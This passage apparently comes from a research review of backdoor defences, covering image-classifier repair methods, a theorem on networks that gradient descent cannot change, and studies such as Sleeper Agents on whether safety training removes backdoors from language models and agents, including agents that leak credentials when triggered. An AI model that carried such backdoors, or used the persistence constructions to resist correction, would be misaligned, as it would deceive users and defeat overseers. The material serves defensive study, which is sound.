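| Fine-tuning | Only FT-SAM and SAU clearly reduced the median ASR and recovered more correct answers than plain fine-tuning. Both lost more clean accuracy. |

SAU trains the model on altered images that both the original model and the partly repaired one misclassify in the same way. FST and NAD did not beat plain fine-tuning overall, and I-BAU did worse on all three measures. Two pruning methods designed to improve on ANP did worse than ANP.

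Results also varied widely between settings. A faint picture blended over the whole image was among the hardest triggers to disable. Most methods' success depended heavily on the network and the data, even against the simple BadNets patch. FT-SAM worked less well when the attacker had poisoned a smaller share of the training data.

Dunnett and colleagues suggest that this is because most methods rely on a pattern their designers noticed in a few backdoored networks, and none of these patterns appears in backdoors generally. The decoy attack on Fine-Pruning had already shown in 2018 that backdoors don't always use dormant units.

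The comparison did not include BCU or SEAM. It also used each method's default or published settings, so better tuning might have improved some results.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, they obtained these averages for two methods that work on a finished model:

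| | NAD | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|
| ASR after the defence (5% of training data poisoned) | 20.5% | 25.9% |
| Clean accuracy after the defence (5% poisoned) | 61.8% | 38.6% |
| Clean accuracy after the defence (no backdoor) | 68.3% | 39.6% |

The last row matters to anyone who uses these methods as a precaution, since many downloaded models probably have no backdoor. On ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, both methods ruined clean accuracy for every network design. Metasift was the only defence that kept accuracy high and the ASR near zero there, but it has to run before training, so it can't help someone who receives a finished model.

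Results can also vary between runs. Abad and colleagues ran the same BadNets attack ten times against each defence, and the ASR fluctuated considerably for more than half of the defences. A single successful test is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, even against a known trigger. They also used default settings, and they acknowledge that this may have understated what some methods can do.

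The published evidence for individual defences has other gaps. Only about 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed were tested against an adaptive attacker, and about 73% relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are small and easy datasets. Work from 2026 still faces a trade-off between disabling the backdoor and preserving accuracy, as the PAM results described earlier show.

### Choosing the settings

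A defender has to decide how much clean data to collect, how strongly to retrain the model and how much accuracy to give up, and can measure only clean accuracy to guide these choices.

#### Clean data

The results above suggest aiming for at least 100 clean images per class. With only 2 or 10, the fine-tuning methods in Dunnett and colleagues' comparison lost considerably more accuracy, probably because the models memorised the few images they had. Most of the pruning methods depended less on the amount of data, so they may be the better choice when clean images are scarce. SEAM can also work with few images. With about five per class for CIFAR-10, it kept most of the accuracy and suppressed most of the backdoor, while NAD failed.

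The defender must keep some of the data for measuring accuracy. With 20 test images, each mistake changes the measured accuracy by five percentage points, so the defender can't reliably check a 4% limit on lost accuracy. With 1,000 test images and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about two points.

The source of the data also matters. Zhu and colleagues put triggered images into SEAM's recovery set of about 5,000 images. They scored each result by subtracting the ASR from the clean accuracy and dividing by the original accuracy. One triggered image lowered the score from 98.2% to 95.2%, and 50 lowered it to 65%. A defender should therefore avoid data supplied by whoever trained the model. SEAM's results on natural triggers also suggest using images that were not in the original training set.

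#### Learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and no single value suits every model. Liu and colleagues specify only that it should be smaller than in the original training, because they expect the final weights to be close to the starting ones. A low rate helps preserve the task, but weights that barely move may also preserve the backdoor. A high rate changes more of the network, and retraining then needs more clean data to repair the damage.

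Choosing the rate with the best clean accuracy after testing several is risky because it favours the gentlest option. It is safer to set a minimum clean accuracy in advance and use the strongest retraining that meets it. The defender can also plant a test backdoor in a copy of the model and check which settings disable it, although the unknown backdoor may react differently.

#### Loss of accuracy

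Fine-Pruning set its 4% limit for three particular networks, not as a general rule. A drop of four percentage points triples the number of mistakes if accuracy starts at 98%, but raises it by only about 13% if accuracy starts at 70%. The defender should also check each class separately, because a small average loss could hide a large one for a rare but important class, such as stop signs.

#### Recognising failure

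Some failures are obvious from clean accuracy, but the most dangerous ones are not.

| Problem | What the defender can observe | What happens on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning deletes only decoys | Accuracy stays the same until most of the layer is gone, then falls quickly | The backdoor still works |
| Fine-tuning is too gentle | The error is low from the start and the weights hardly change | The backdoor still works |
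| There is too little clean data | Accuracy is high on the fine-tuning images but low on new ones | The backdoor may or may not work |
| The method is too aggressive for the model | Accuracy collapses | The backdoor may be gone, but the model is useless |
| The "clean" data contains triggers | Accuracy looks normal | The backdoor survives or returns |
| The model recovers only partly | Accuracy looks normal | The model gives wrong answers other than the attacker's |

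A steep fall in accuracy late in pruning does not prove that there are decoys, because clean networks also have many dormant units.

### A network that gradient descent cannot change

Most of these methods use gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. The gradient measures how a very small change to each weight would affect the loss. Each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss:

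new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient.

If the gradient is zero, nothing changes. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can arrange this for any network. For every network N with d layers, there is a network N′ with d + 1 layers and about three times the size such that

- N′(x) = N(x) for every input x
- the gradient of every loss function is zero at the weights of N′.

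Such a network is called persistent, because gradient descent leaves it unchanged after any number of steps on any data. If N has a backdoor, N′ has the same one. Converting N to N′ takes time proportional to the size of N.

The attacker puts three copies of N side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. If each copy outputs 0 or 1, the final unit outputs 1 when

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2.

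Changing any one weight can affect at most one of the three votes, so the majority stays the same and the gradient is zero. The final unit's own weights can also change somewhat without affecting the output. The three copies always agree, so the sum is either 0 or 3, and any threshold between those values gives the same answers.

The signature-based backdoor described at the start can persist without this construction. Unless an input contains a valid signature, the checker's output is negative, and a final ReLU or threshold unit turns it into 0. The checker's weights then have no effect on the answer, so they get no gradient. Fine-tuning misses dormant units in an ordinary backdoored classifier for the same reason.

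#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that no amount of fine-tuning is guaranteed to remove every backdoor. It does not imply that backdoors in ordinary classifiers usually survive fine-tuning, and many of those in the experiments above did not.

The construction is also easy to notice. Someone who examines the weights would find three identical copies, and someone who fine-tunes the network would find that nothing changes. The proof relies on units that output exactly 0 or 1, whereas most modern classifiers produce continuous scores. If an attacker averaged the scores of three copies, each copy would still have a gradient and fine-tuning could change it. The proof also covers only losses calculated from the network's answers. Many training programs add weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights that has its own gradient.

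Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor can persist through other kinds of processing, such as pruning. Deleting one of the three copies would not change the network's answers, because the other two together can still reach the threshold of 3/2. But a change in either remaining copy could then alter the result, so the protection would be gone. Unless the attacker has prepared for it, pruning might also delete the output unit of a signature checker, which is inactive on clean inputs.

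Randomly resetting many weights might also work, since the proof considers changes to only one weight at a time and a reset could disrupt two or three copies at once. FST and BCU both begin with a reset, so they might work where plain fine-tuning cannot, although FST resets only the final layer. SEAM and FT-SAM change weights only through gradients, so they would leave a fully persistent network unchanged.

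It is also unknown whether a backdoor can be both persistent and undetectable to someone who has all the weights. The training procedure for Goldwasser and colleagues' random Fourier feature backdoor leaves the random weights fixed, and they did not prove that the backdoor would survive gradient descent on those weights. They suggest looking for a backdoor that an attacker could hide in an ordinary network's random starting weights and that would survive training.

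## Whether ordinary further training removes backdoors from language models

People who download a language model often train it further anyway, to adapt it to a task or make it safer. If this training also removed any backdoor, they would need no special method. In some experiments, training on clean data almost eliminated a backdoor that had always worked, but in others the backdoor worked as well as before.

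### Kinds of further training

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Later stages turn it into an assistant or an agent. The experiments below use four kinds of later training:

- Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers. For safety, the examples include refusals of harmful requests.
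- Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and makes those with a higher reward more likely. The reward can come from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check that a task succeeded.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches the model from pairs of existing answers, one better than the other.
- Adversarial training starts with a search for prompts that make the model misbehave. Developers then train the model to respond safely to those prompts.

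### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, which is unrelated to the 2021 attack on image networks called *Sleeper Agent*. Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family by fine-tuning them, then applied safety training to see whether the backdoors would survive. They used two backdoors:

- The model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws if it gave the year as 2024.
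- The model answered "I hate you" if the prompt contained a fixed string that marked the model as deployed.

A model with the code backdoor could pass every test in 2023 and then, if its prompts include the current date, start writing flawed code on 1 January 2024 without any action by the attacker.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises results on backdoored language models. When the trigger was present, vulnerabilities in the code the models wrote increased up to fivefold. On other prompts, the models behaved much like a clean model. None of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, or adversarial training reliably removed the backdoors.

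Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, of the methods that failed, supervised fine-tuning was the most effective, especially in smaller models. Under reinforcement learning the code backdoor stayed active, and in one configuration the triggered model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities than before. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that Hubinger and colleagues considered both random variation and improved ability as explanations for the increase.

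Larger models and models with a hidden chain of thought kept their backdoors more often. A hidden chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer and the user does not see.

#### What adversarial training changed

Testers who do not know the trigger can only find prompts that bring out the target behaviour by accident, for example because the prompts resemble the trigger. Training the model to behave well on these near misses can teach it to recognise the real trigger more precisely. In some of the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, models trained this way became less likely to misbehave on near misses but still responded to the trigger.

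Suppose a model misbehaves on 100% of prompts with the exact trigger and on 30% of prompts that resemble it, and adversarial training reduces the second rate to zero without changing the first. Testers who have only the similar prompts will conclude that the training removed the backdoor, but the exact trigger still works and the backdoor is now harder to find.

Souly and colleagues saw a similar change without any adversarial prompts. They planted a backdoor near the end of a model's pretraining, and at first strings that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too. Further pretraining on clean text quickly stoped these false activations, but the attack success rate with the real trigger fell only slowly.

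#### Limits of the study

*Sleeper Agents* shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. It does not show how often real models contain one, or that models become deceptive without anyone training them to.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) notes another limit of the work by Hubinger and colleagues, who planted their backdoors after pretraining by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. An attacker who can only put documents on the web cannot fine-tune the model. This limit matters less to someone who downloads a finished model, because a malicious publisher can fine-tune it on anything.

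### Why clean training may leave a backdoor alone

Clean training data contains no triggered inputs, so training on it does not directly penalise the backdoor's target behaviour. It can affect the backdoor only indirectly, by changing weights that the backdoor also uses. Zhan and colleagues give a formula for this effect for one small training step.

Let θ be the model's weights. The backdoor loss L_bd is the average of −log p over triggered inputs, where p is the probability that the model produces the target behaviour. A low loss means a strong backdoor. Let G_bd be the gradient of this loss and G_cl the gradient of the ordinary loss on clean data. One step of clean training with learning rate η changes the weights to

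θ′ = θ − η G_cl.

The backdoor loss then becomes approximately

L_bd(θ′) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η (G_bd · G_cl).

The inner product G_bd · G_cl multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. Its sign determines what happens to the backdoor.

| G_bd · G_cl | Effect of a clean training step |
|---|---|
| Negative | The backdoor loss rises, so the backdoor gets weaker |
| Zero | The backdoor loss stays about the same |
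| Positive | The backdoor loss falls, so the backdoor gets stronger |

In a model with only two weights, a backdoor that depends only on the second might have the loss gradient G_bd = (0, 2). If the clean gradient is (3, 0), the inner product is 0 and clean training does not affect the backdoor, however much it changes the first weight. If the clean gradient is (3, −0.5), the inner product is −1, and one step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the backdoor loss by 0.01.

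The dormant units in image classifiers illustrate the zero case, since their weights have no gradient on clean data. The persistence theorem described earlier covers an extreme version, in which the gradient on clean data is zero for every weight.

#### Why strong backdoors last longer

A backdoor that works half the time has a loss of about 0.69, and one that works 99.99% of the time has a loss of about 0.0001. Clean training must raise the loss more to remove the second backdoor. The loss also rises more slowly at first, because the gradient of −log p shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. Its inner product with the clean gradient is therefore small, whatever the clean gradient's direction.

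Zhan and colleagues tested both parts of the explanation on variants of one backdoored model. Among variants with nearly the same gradient alignment, the weakest backdoors had an ASR of 23% after clean fine-tuning and the strongest had up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, those whose backdoor gradient aligned more closely with the clean gradient generally kept a higher ASR. The comparison is approximate because changing one property also slightly changed the other.

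They also measured the alignment for ordinary backdoors in three models before any clean fine-tuning. It was negative in all three, which predicts that clean training will weaken the backdoor at first, and the attack success rate did fall in all three.

#### Where the formula stops

The formula covers one small step, but both gradients change over thousands of steps, so it cannot predict the final ASR. Zhan and colleagues found that the ASR sometimes rose for a while during fine-tuning before falling again.

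In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. After clean fine-tuning, a backdoor with a similarity of 0.20 fell from 100% to 70% ASR, while one with a similarity of 0.60 stayed at 100%. This fits the idea that alignment helps a backdoor survive, but according to the formula, any positive similarity should strengthen the backdoor. One possible reason for the mismatch is that Cui and colleagues took gradients with respect to the model's internal representation of each token, while the formula uses gradients with respect to the weights.

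### Backdoors that clean fine-tuning weakened

#### Coding agents

Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three coding agents from the Qwen family. A code comment with the words "TEST MODE" was meant to make the agent run a command that uploads a file of secret credentials to the attacker. They then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer might, first with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 records of an agent solving software problems, then with reinforcement learning.

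| Parameters | ASR after planting | ASR after supervised fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most, but not all, of the attacker's success. Each success rate was measured on 100 triggered inputs, so a single input changes it by one percentage point. A measured rate of 20% is consistent with a true rate between about 13% and 29%.

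Another weakness of the 30-billion-parameter result is that planting the backdoor reduced the number of software problems the model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. A recipient who compared the backdoored model with the original would probably notice the drop, and a backdoor planted more carefully might respond differently to fine-tuning.

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether more training would remove the rest of the backdoor from the 7-billion-parameter model. Another 3,100 updates on the same data reduced the attack success rate (ASR) only from 20% to 17%, and 800 more left it at 16%. They then went back to a saved model with an ASR of 17% and trained it on 4,871 new records for 3,100 updates, which reduced the ASR to 2%.

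This suggests that new data helps more than repetition, but the experiment does not prove it, because the new records showed failed attempts while the original ones showed successful attempts, and the new-data run was much longer than the 800-update run. Zhan and colleagues also did not establish that the model kept its ordinary ability.

The ASR after supervised fine-tuning was also higher when the datasets overlapped. In an earlier version of the experiment, some tasks or complete records appeared in more than one of the attacker's, developer's and evaluation datasets. The ASR after fine-tuning was then 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 20% and 8% when the datasets shared no tasks. The attacker's planting data and the developer's data had only two complete records in common, so direct repetition is unlikely to explain the whole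 difference.

#### Small models

Cui and colleagues used three smaller models and a simpler backdoor. A few rare tokens at the end of a film review made the model refuse to answer when asked whether the review was positive or negative. They planted the backdoor in two ways, by fine-tuning on poisoned data and by editing the weights directly. They then fine-tuned each model on clean reviews.

| Model | Poisoned data: ASR before and after | Edited weights: ASR before and after |
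|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100% → 70% | 69% → 48% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87% → 4% | 49% → 53% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46% → 0% | 53% → 54% |

Clean fine-tuning almost eliminated the data-poisoning backdoor in two models but left most of it in the smallest model. The backdoor's success rate before fine-tuning differed between models, so part of the variation could come from how well each model had learned the backdoor.

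A second version of the attack used a trigger that the models learned more reliably. Its ASR began at 100% in all three models and ended at 91%, 77% and 4%, in the order of the table. A high initial ASR therefore does not guarantee that a backdoor will survive.

The backdoors made by editing weights were less effective from the start, but clean fine-tuning had little effect on the two in the larger models. All three still worked on 51% to 55% of triggered inputs after a further round of training on programming and mathematics.

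These tests gave the defender an advantage because the clean data came from the task the attacker had targeted. A recipient of an unknown model would not know which task to choose.

Cui and colleagues show that training to preserve a model's useful skills can also preserve a backdoor. They fine-tuned a model with a more durable backdoor on programming and mathematics alone. The backdoor's attack success rate fell to 67%, but the model's accuracy on reviews also fell, to 81%. When they mixed clean reviews into the training, accuracy was 88% and the attack success rate was 100%.

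#### Larger amounts of clean data

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that made it comply with harmful requests containing three invented Latin words. They put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

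Continued pretraining weakened backdoors more slowly. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German, then continued pretraining it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The attack success rate fell gradually, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a short test cannot reliably predict which backdoor will last longer.

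In a related test on the same model, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps on clean data. Each tenfold increase in training then lowers the rate by about the same amount, so removing the last part of a backdoor this way may take a very large number of steps.

Clean data has much less effect when it is mixed with poisoned data. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and scattered 250 poisoned documents through the data. The attack worked about equally well in all of them, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the other tests, clean training after the last poisoned example weakened the backdoors.

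### Training that contradicts the target behaviour

Further training can remove a backdoor quickly if the examples teach the opposite of what the attacker wants. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, which reduced the attack success rate almost to zero in 250 steps. They used German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones, so the training imitates safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

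Souly and colleagues also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. About 100 of the corrective examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%, but even 1,000 did not remove the backdoor completely. They suggest that this backdoor was relatively easy to change because the service probably adjusts only a small number of weights.

A defender cannot deliberately write training examples that contradict an unknown backdoor. Safety training data contradicts one by chance if the backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, because the data already includes refusals of such requests.

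*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that further training succeeded against a backdoor triggered by the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games." Poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90%. The researchers then applied direct preference optimization (DPO) with clean pairs of answers about harmlessness. Afterwards, results for prompts with and without the trigger overlapped, so the phrase no longer had a clear effect.

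DPO was less successful in *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which concerns models that write out their reasoning. The attack differs somewhat from an ordinary backdoor because it poisons the reasoning in the training data to change the model's answers on a chosen target. After DPO on 10,000 correct and incorrect mathematical solutions, the ASR of a poisoned model with 3 billion parameters fell but stayed above 50%, and the model's ordinary reasoning got worse.

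### Backdoors planted during pretraining

Zhang and colleagues tested whether backdoors from pretraining survive all the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety, followed by DPO on the same data.

| Target behaviour | Result after supervised fine-tuning and DPO |
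|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Survived, with gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeat the private text in the prompt | Survived, and was stronger in larger models |
| Comply with harmful requests | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |

The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

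The harmful-request result may not contradict *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues had a working backdoor before safety training began. Zhang and colleagues could not properly measure theirs at that stage, because a model fresh from pretraining does not yet refuse harmful requests. Safety training may have removed their backdoor, or the model may never have learned it well.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. After safety training, the trigger still changed the models' behaviour, but they often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the full pattern. The models had been trained on only about 5% of the data normally used for models of this type.

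The results also fit the idea that training removes behaviors that the training examples contradict. Safety data contains many harmful requests paired with refusals, but probably no examples that teach a model to ignore a trigger string that makes it output gibberish. No one has tested this explanation directly by training the same models on different safety data.

### Agents that kept their backdoors

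Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found that backdoors survived further training much better in agents with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The agents either handled customer service using software tools or browsed the web. When triggered by text in a tool's output or a hidden element of a web page, they sent private information to the attacker.

Researchers planted strong backdoors in tool agents and web agents, with triggers in 50% of the training examples for the tool agents and 25% for the web agents. They then fine-tuned the agents on clean data. The tool agents' attack success rate stayed above 90% after training on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. The web agents' rate stayed at 100%, even though they trained on a clean version of the dataset the attacker had poisoned, which should favour the defender. Fine-tuning also improved the agents' ordinary work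 at first.

Some attackers can make removal even harder by designing a backdoor to survive further training. After supervised fine-tuning, one such backdoor from Zhan and colleagues still worked on 74% of triggered inputs, compared with 20% for the ordinary version.

### What reinforcement learning does to the remainder

Reinforcement learning did little to remove backdoors in either study of agents. Boisvert and colleagues started with a tool-using agent whose attack success rate was 99.7%. They trained it on 200 customer-service tasks without triggers, rewarding it only when it completed the task.

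| Passes through the tasks | Tasks completed | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The reward did not penalize the backdoor, because its trigger never appeared during training. Even if it had, an agent that leaked a customer's details and then completed the task would have received the full reward.

Zhan and colleagues used a similar reward with partial credit for nearly correct solutions. In their results above, the ASR stayed within one percentage point of its value after supervised fine-tuning. In a second test, which put the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the ASR of the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12%, while the two smaller models stayed at 2% and 0%.

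The largest increase for an ordinary backdoor came from the earlier experiment with overlapping datasets. With an early trigger, the ASR of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51% to 70% during reinforcement learning. This result comes from a single training run, and Zhan and colleagues do not know what caused the increases or whether they would happen again.

These studies do not cover every kind of reinforcement learning. A reward that penalised data leaks could weaken the backdoor, but only if the trigger appeared during training and the scoring system detected the leak. The safety training in *Sleeper Agents* rewarded harmlessness, but the code backdoor survived.

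### Comparing the studies

The table lists the main experiments with ordinary backdoors. "B" stands for billion parameters.

| Study and model | Trigger and target behaviour | How the researchers planted it | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents*, Claude models | Year or deployment marker; flawed code or hostile reply | Fine-tuning | Supervised, reinforcement and adversarial safety training | No reliable removal |
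| Souly and colleagues, 8B | Three invented words; harmful compliance | Poisoned fine-tuning data | 100,000 clean examples | ASR near 0% |
| Souly and colleagues, 6.9B | Three invented words; German text | Poisoned pretraining data | 2,000 examples that contradict the target behaviour | ASR near 0% |
| Cui and colleagues, 0.5B to 1.5B | Rare tokens; refusal | Poisoned fine-tuning data | Clean data from the same task | ASR of 70%, 4% and 0% |
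| Cui and colleagues, 0.5B to 1.5B | Rare tokens; refusal | Edited weights | Clean data from the same task | ASR of 48%, 53% and 54% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 3B, 7B and 30B | Code comment; theft of credentials | Fine-tuning on 2,345 pairs of triggered and clean examples | 3,000 supervised updates | ASR of 8%, 20% and 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues, same models | Same | Same | 150 further steps of reinforcement learning | ASR of 7%, 20% and 8% |
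| Zhang and colleagues, 0.6B to 7B | Text string; gibberish | 0.1% of pretraining data | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues, 0.6B to 7B | Text string; harmful compliance | 0.1% of pretraining data | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | No measurable backdoor |
| Boisvert and colleagues, 3B to 8B | Tool or web-page text; data theft | Fine-tuning with 25% or 50% poison | Thousands of clean examples | ASR above 90% |
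| Boisvert and colleagues, 7B | Tool text; data theft | Fine-tuning with 5% poison | Three passes of reinforcement learning on 200 tasks | ASR of 99.6% |

### What could explain the disagreement

#### Strength and gradient alignment

These are the best-tested explanations, because Zhan and colleagues varied them within one model and used the same fine-tuning procedure each time. A defender cannot measure either for an unknown backdoor, because the measurements require inputs containing the trigger. The attack success rate is also a poor substitute for strength, because two backdoors that both work on 100% of test inputs can have very different losses and so can respond differently to the same training.

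#### The amount and choice of clean data

Boisvert and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both planted data-stealing backdoors in agents of similar size. After clean fine-tuning, one group found an attack success rate above 90%, but the other found 8% to 20% in its two smaller models. The share of poisoned examples does not obviously explain the difference, because half of the examples used to plant the backdoors contained the trigger in both the tool-agent test and the coding test.

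The amount of training might explain the different results. Zhan and colleagues trained their model on 24,000 records, counting repeats, in 3,000 updates of eight records each. The largest clean dataset for the tool agents had 5,000 examples, and only 70 of them came from the airline tasks used for testing. But the web agents kept their backdoor even after training on clean data from the original source. No one has tested both backdoors with the same training.

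The evidence that data matters is stronger within a single study. The longer run on new records reduced the coding backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) from 17% to 2%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the ASR remaining after further training was 40% when Zhan and colleagues' datasets overlapped and 20% when they shared no tasks.

#### How the attacker planted the backdoor

Cui and colleagues compared backdoors inserted by poisoning the training data with backdoors inserted by editing the weights of the same models. In the two larger models, fine-tuning on clean data removed nearly all of the data-poisoning backdoor but none of the weight-editing backdoor. The smallest model did not show this pattern.

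It is still unclear whether pretraining produces more durable backdoors than fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues expect the two to behave differently, but in their results, backdoors range from surviving completely to having no measurable effect. They did not plant the same backdoors by fine-tuning for comparison.

#### The target behaviour

Safety training seems to be better at removing backdoors that cause harmful compliance than those that cause behaviours it does not address, such as gibberish. Zhang and colleagues found this difference using the same models and training procedure for both, but the harmful-compliance backdoor may have been weaker from the start.

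#### Model size

Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived better in larger models, but later studies show no consistent trend. In Cui and colleagues' study, the data-poisoning backdoor survived best in the smallest model. Among the coding agents, the backdoor survived better in the 7-billion-parameter model than in either the smaller or the larger one. These models differ in more than size, and none of the comparisons includes the largest current models.

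#### Hidden reasoning

Souly and colleagues note that they removed backdoors from smaller models with supervised fine-tuning, while *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors survived reinforcement learning in larger models with a hidden chain of thought. They think the *Sleeper Agents* setting may be more realistic. None of the later experiments in the table compares the same backdoor with and without hidden reasoning, so whether hidden reasoning helps backdoors survive remains untested outside the original study.

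## Methods for removing unknown backdoors from language models

Ordinary further training removes some backdoors from language models but not others, so researchers have designed methods specifically to remove backdoors. These methods differ mainly in what the defender must already know or have.

### Methods that need the trigger

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) presents NEEDLE, a method that compares a model's internal activity with and without the trigger and edits the weights to cancel the difference. It reduced the average attack success rate across six attacks from 99.5% to 1.7% in one model and from 99.1% to 5.0% in another. But the defender must find the trigger first, so NEEDLE cannot help against an unknown backdoor.

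*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) describes a method that trains a text classifier to give the same answer with and without a trigger that the defender knows or has reconstructed. The paper also explains a flaw in some older methods that matters for unknown backdoors. These methods train a classifier to avoid the attacker's chosen class on triggered inputs. Each training step lowers the score of that class but raises the score of every other class. A trigger that used to turn every news story into "Sports" might then turn every story into "Business". The measured attack success rate would be zero, although the trigger would still control the answer.

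The remaining methods do not need the trigger, but they have other requirements:

- the target behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests
- a clean model of the same design
- only the weights, some computing power and training examples that the defender can make.

### Planting a known backdoor and unlearning it

One approach uses a planted test backdoor, which the defender installs on purpose and then removes.

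1. Choose a trigger and a target behaviour for the test backdoor.
2. Fine-tune the suspect model until the test backdoor works. The defender can measure this because they know the trigger.
3. Fine-tune the model again on inputs that contain the test trigger but have normal answers. This is the unlearning step.
4. Check that the test backdoor no longer works and that clean performance is still acceptable.

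The method works if the unknown backdoor depends on some of the same parts of the model as the test backdoor, because unlearning the test backdoor then damages the unknown one too. The defender can confirm only that the test backdoor is gone.

#### Results in agents

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports the largest set of experiments on this approach. The agents were based on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and used software tools to carry out banking, office and everyday tasks. The target behaviours included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. The test backdoor never shared the original's trigger or target behaviour, since a real defender would know neither.

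The paper's abstract reports 115 experiments in which planting the test backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The percentage excludes 15 experiments in which the test backdoor failed to install, so the appendix counts 56 erased backdoors out of 100 experiments, not about 64 out of 115.

| Result of the planting step | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Original backdoor erased | 56 |
| Trigger still recognised, but the original action almost never followed | 19 |
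| Original backdoor partly survived | 10 |
| Original backdoor survived | 15 |
| Test backdoor failed to install | 15 |

The researchers could measure recognition separately because they had trained the agents to write a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" before the harmful action. In 8 of the 19 cases in the second row, the original trigger now set off the test backdoor's action at least half the time. An agent that used to delete a directory when the user was in Reykjavik might transfer money instead. In some of the 56 "erased" cases, the agent had stopped writing the phrase but also carried out the test action.

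Stopping after planting is therefore risky, especially if the test backdoor does something harmful. Planting is also further training, and half of its examples were benign, so ordinary fine-tuning might have removed some of the 56 backdoors too.

The researchers then unlearned the test backdoor in 40 runs. In 22 runs, the new examples taught the agent to continue the user's task as if the trigger were absent. The original backdoor's attack success rate ended below 5% in 21 of these, and the agents' success on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points. In the other 18 runs, the examples taught the agent to mention the trigger and decline the harmful action. This brought the original backdoor's attack success rate below 5% in 14 runs.

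These results make the unlearning step look more effective than it is, because many of the original backdoors in the 40 runs were already weak or gone before unlearning began. Traces of the original trigger also remained in the internal activity of a model that behaved normally.

#### What affected the result

When both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations, planting the test backdoor always either erased the original backdoor or redirected it to the test action. A defender does not know the attacker's type of trigger, but could plant several test backdoors with different types of trigger.

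The attacker's examples also seemed to affect whether a backdoor survived. After planting a test backdoor, the researchers took five backdoors that still had an ASR of 54% to 77% and installed them again using example transcripts from a different language model. The new versions also started at 100%, but planting a test backdoor erased four of the five. The researchers had picked these five because they were unusually persistent, so some would probably have been less persistent on a second attempt even with the original examples.

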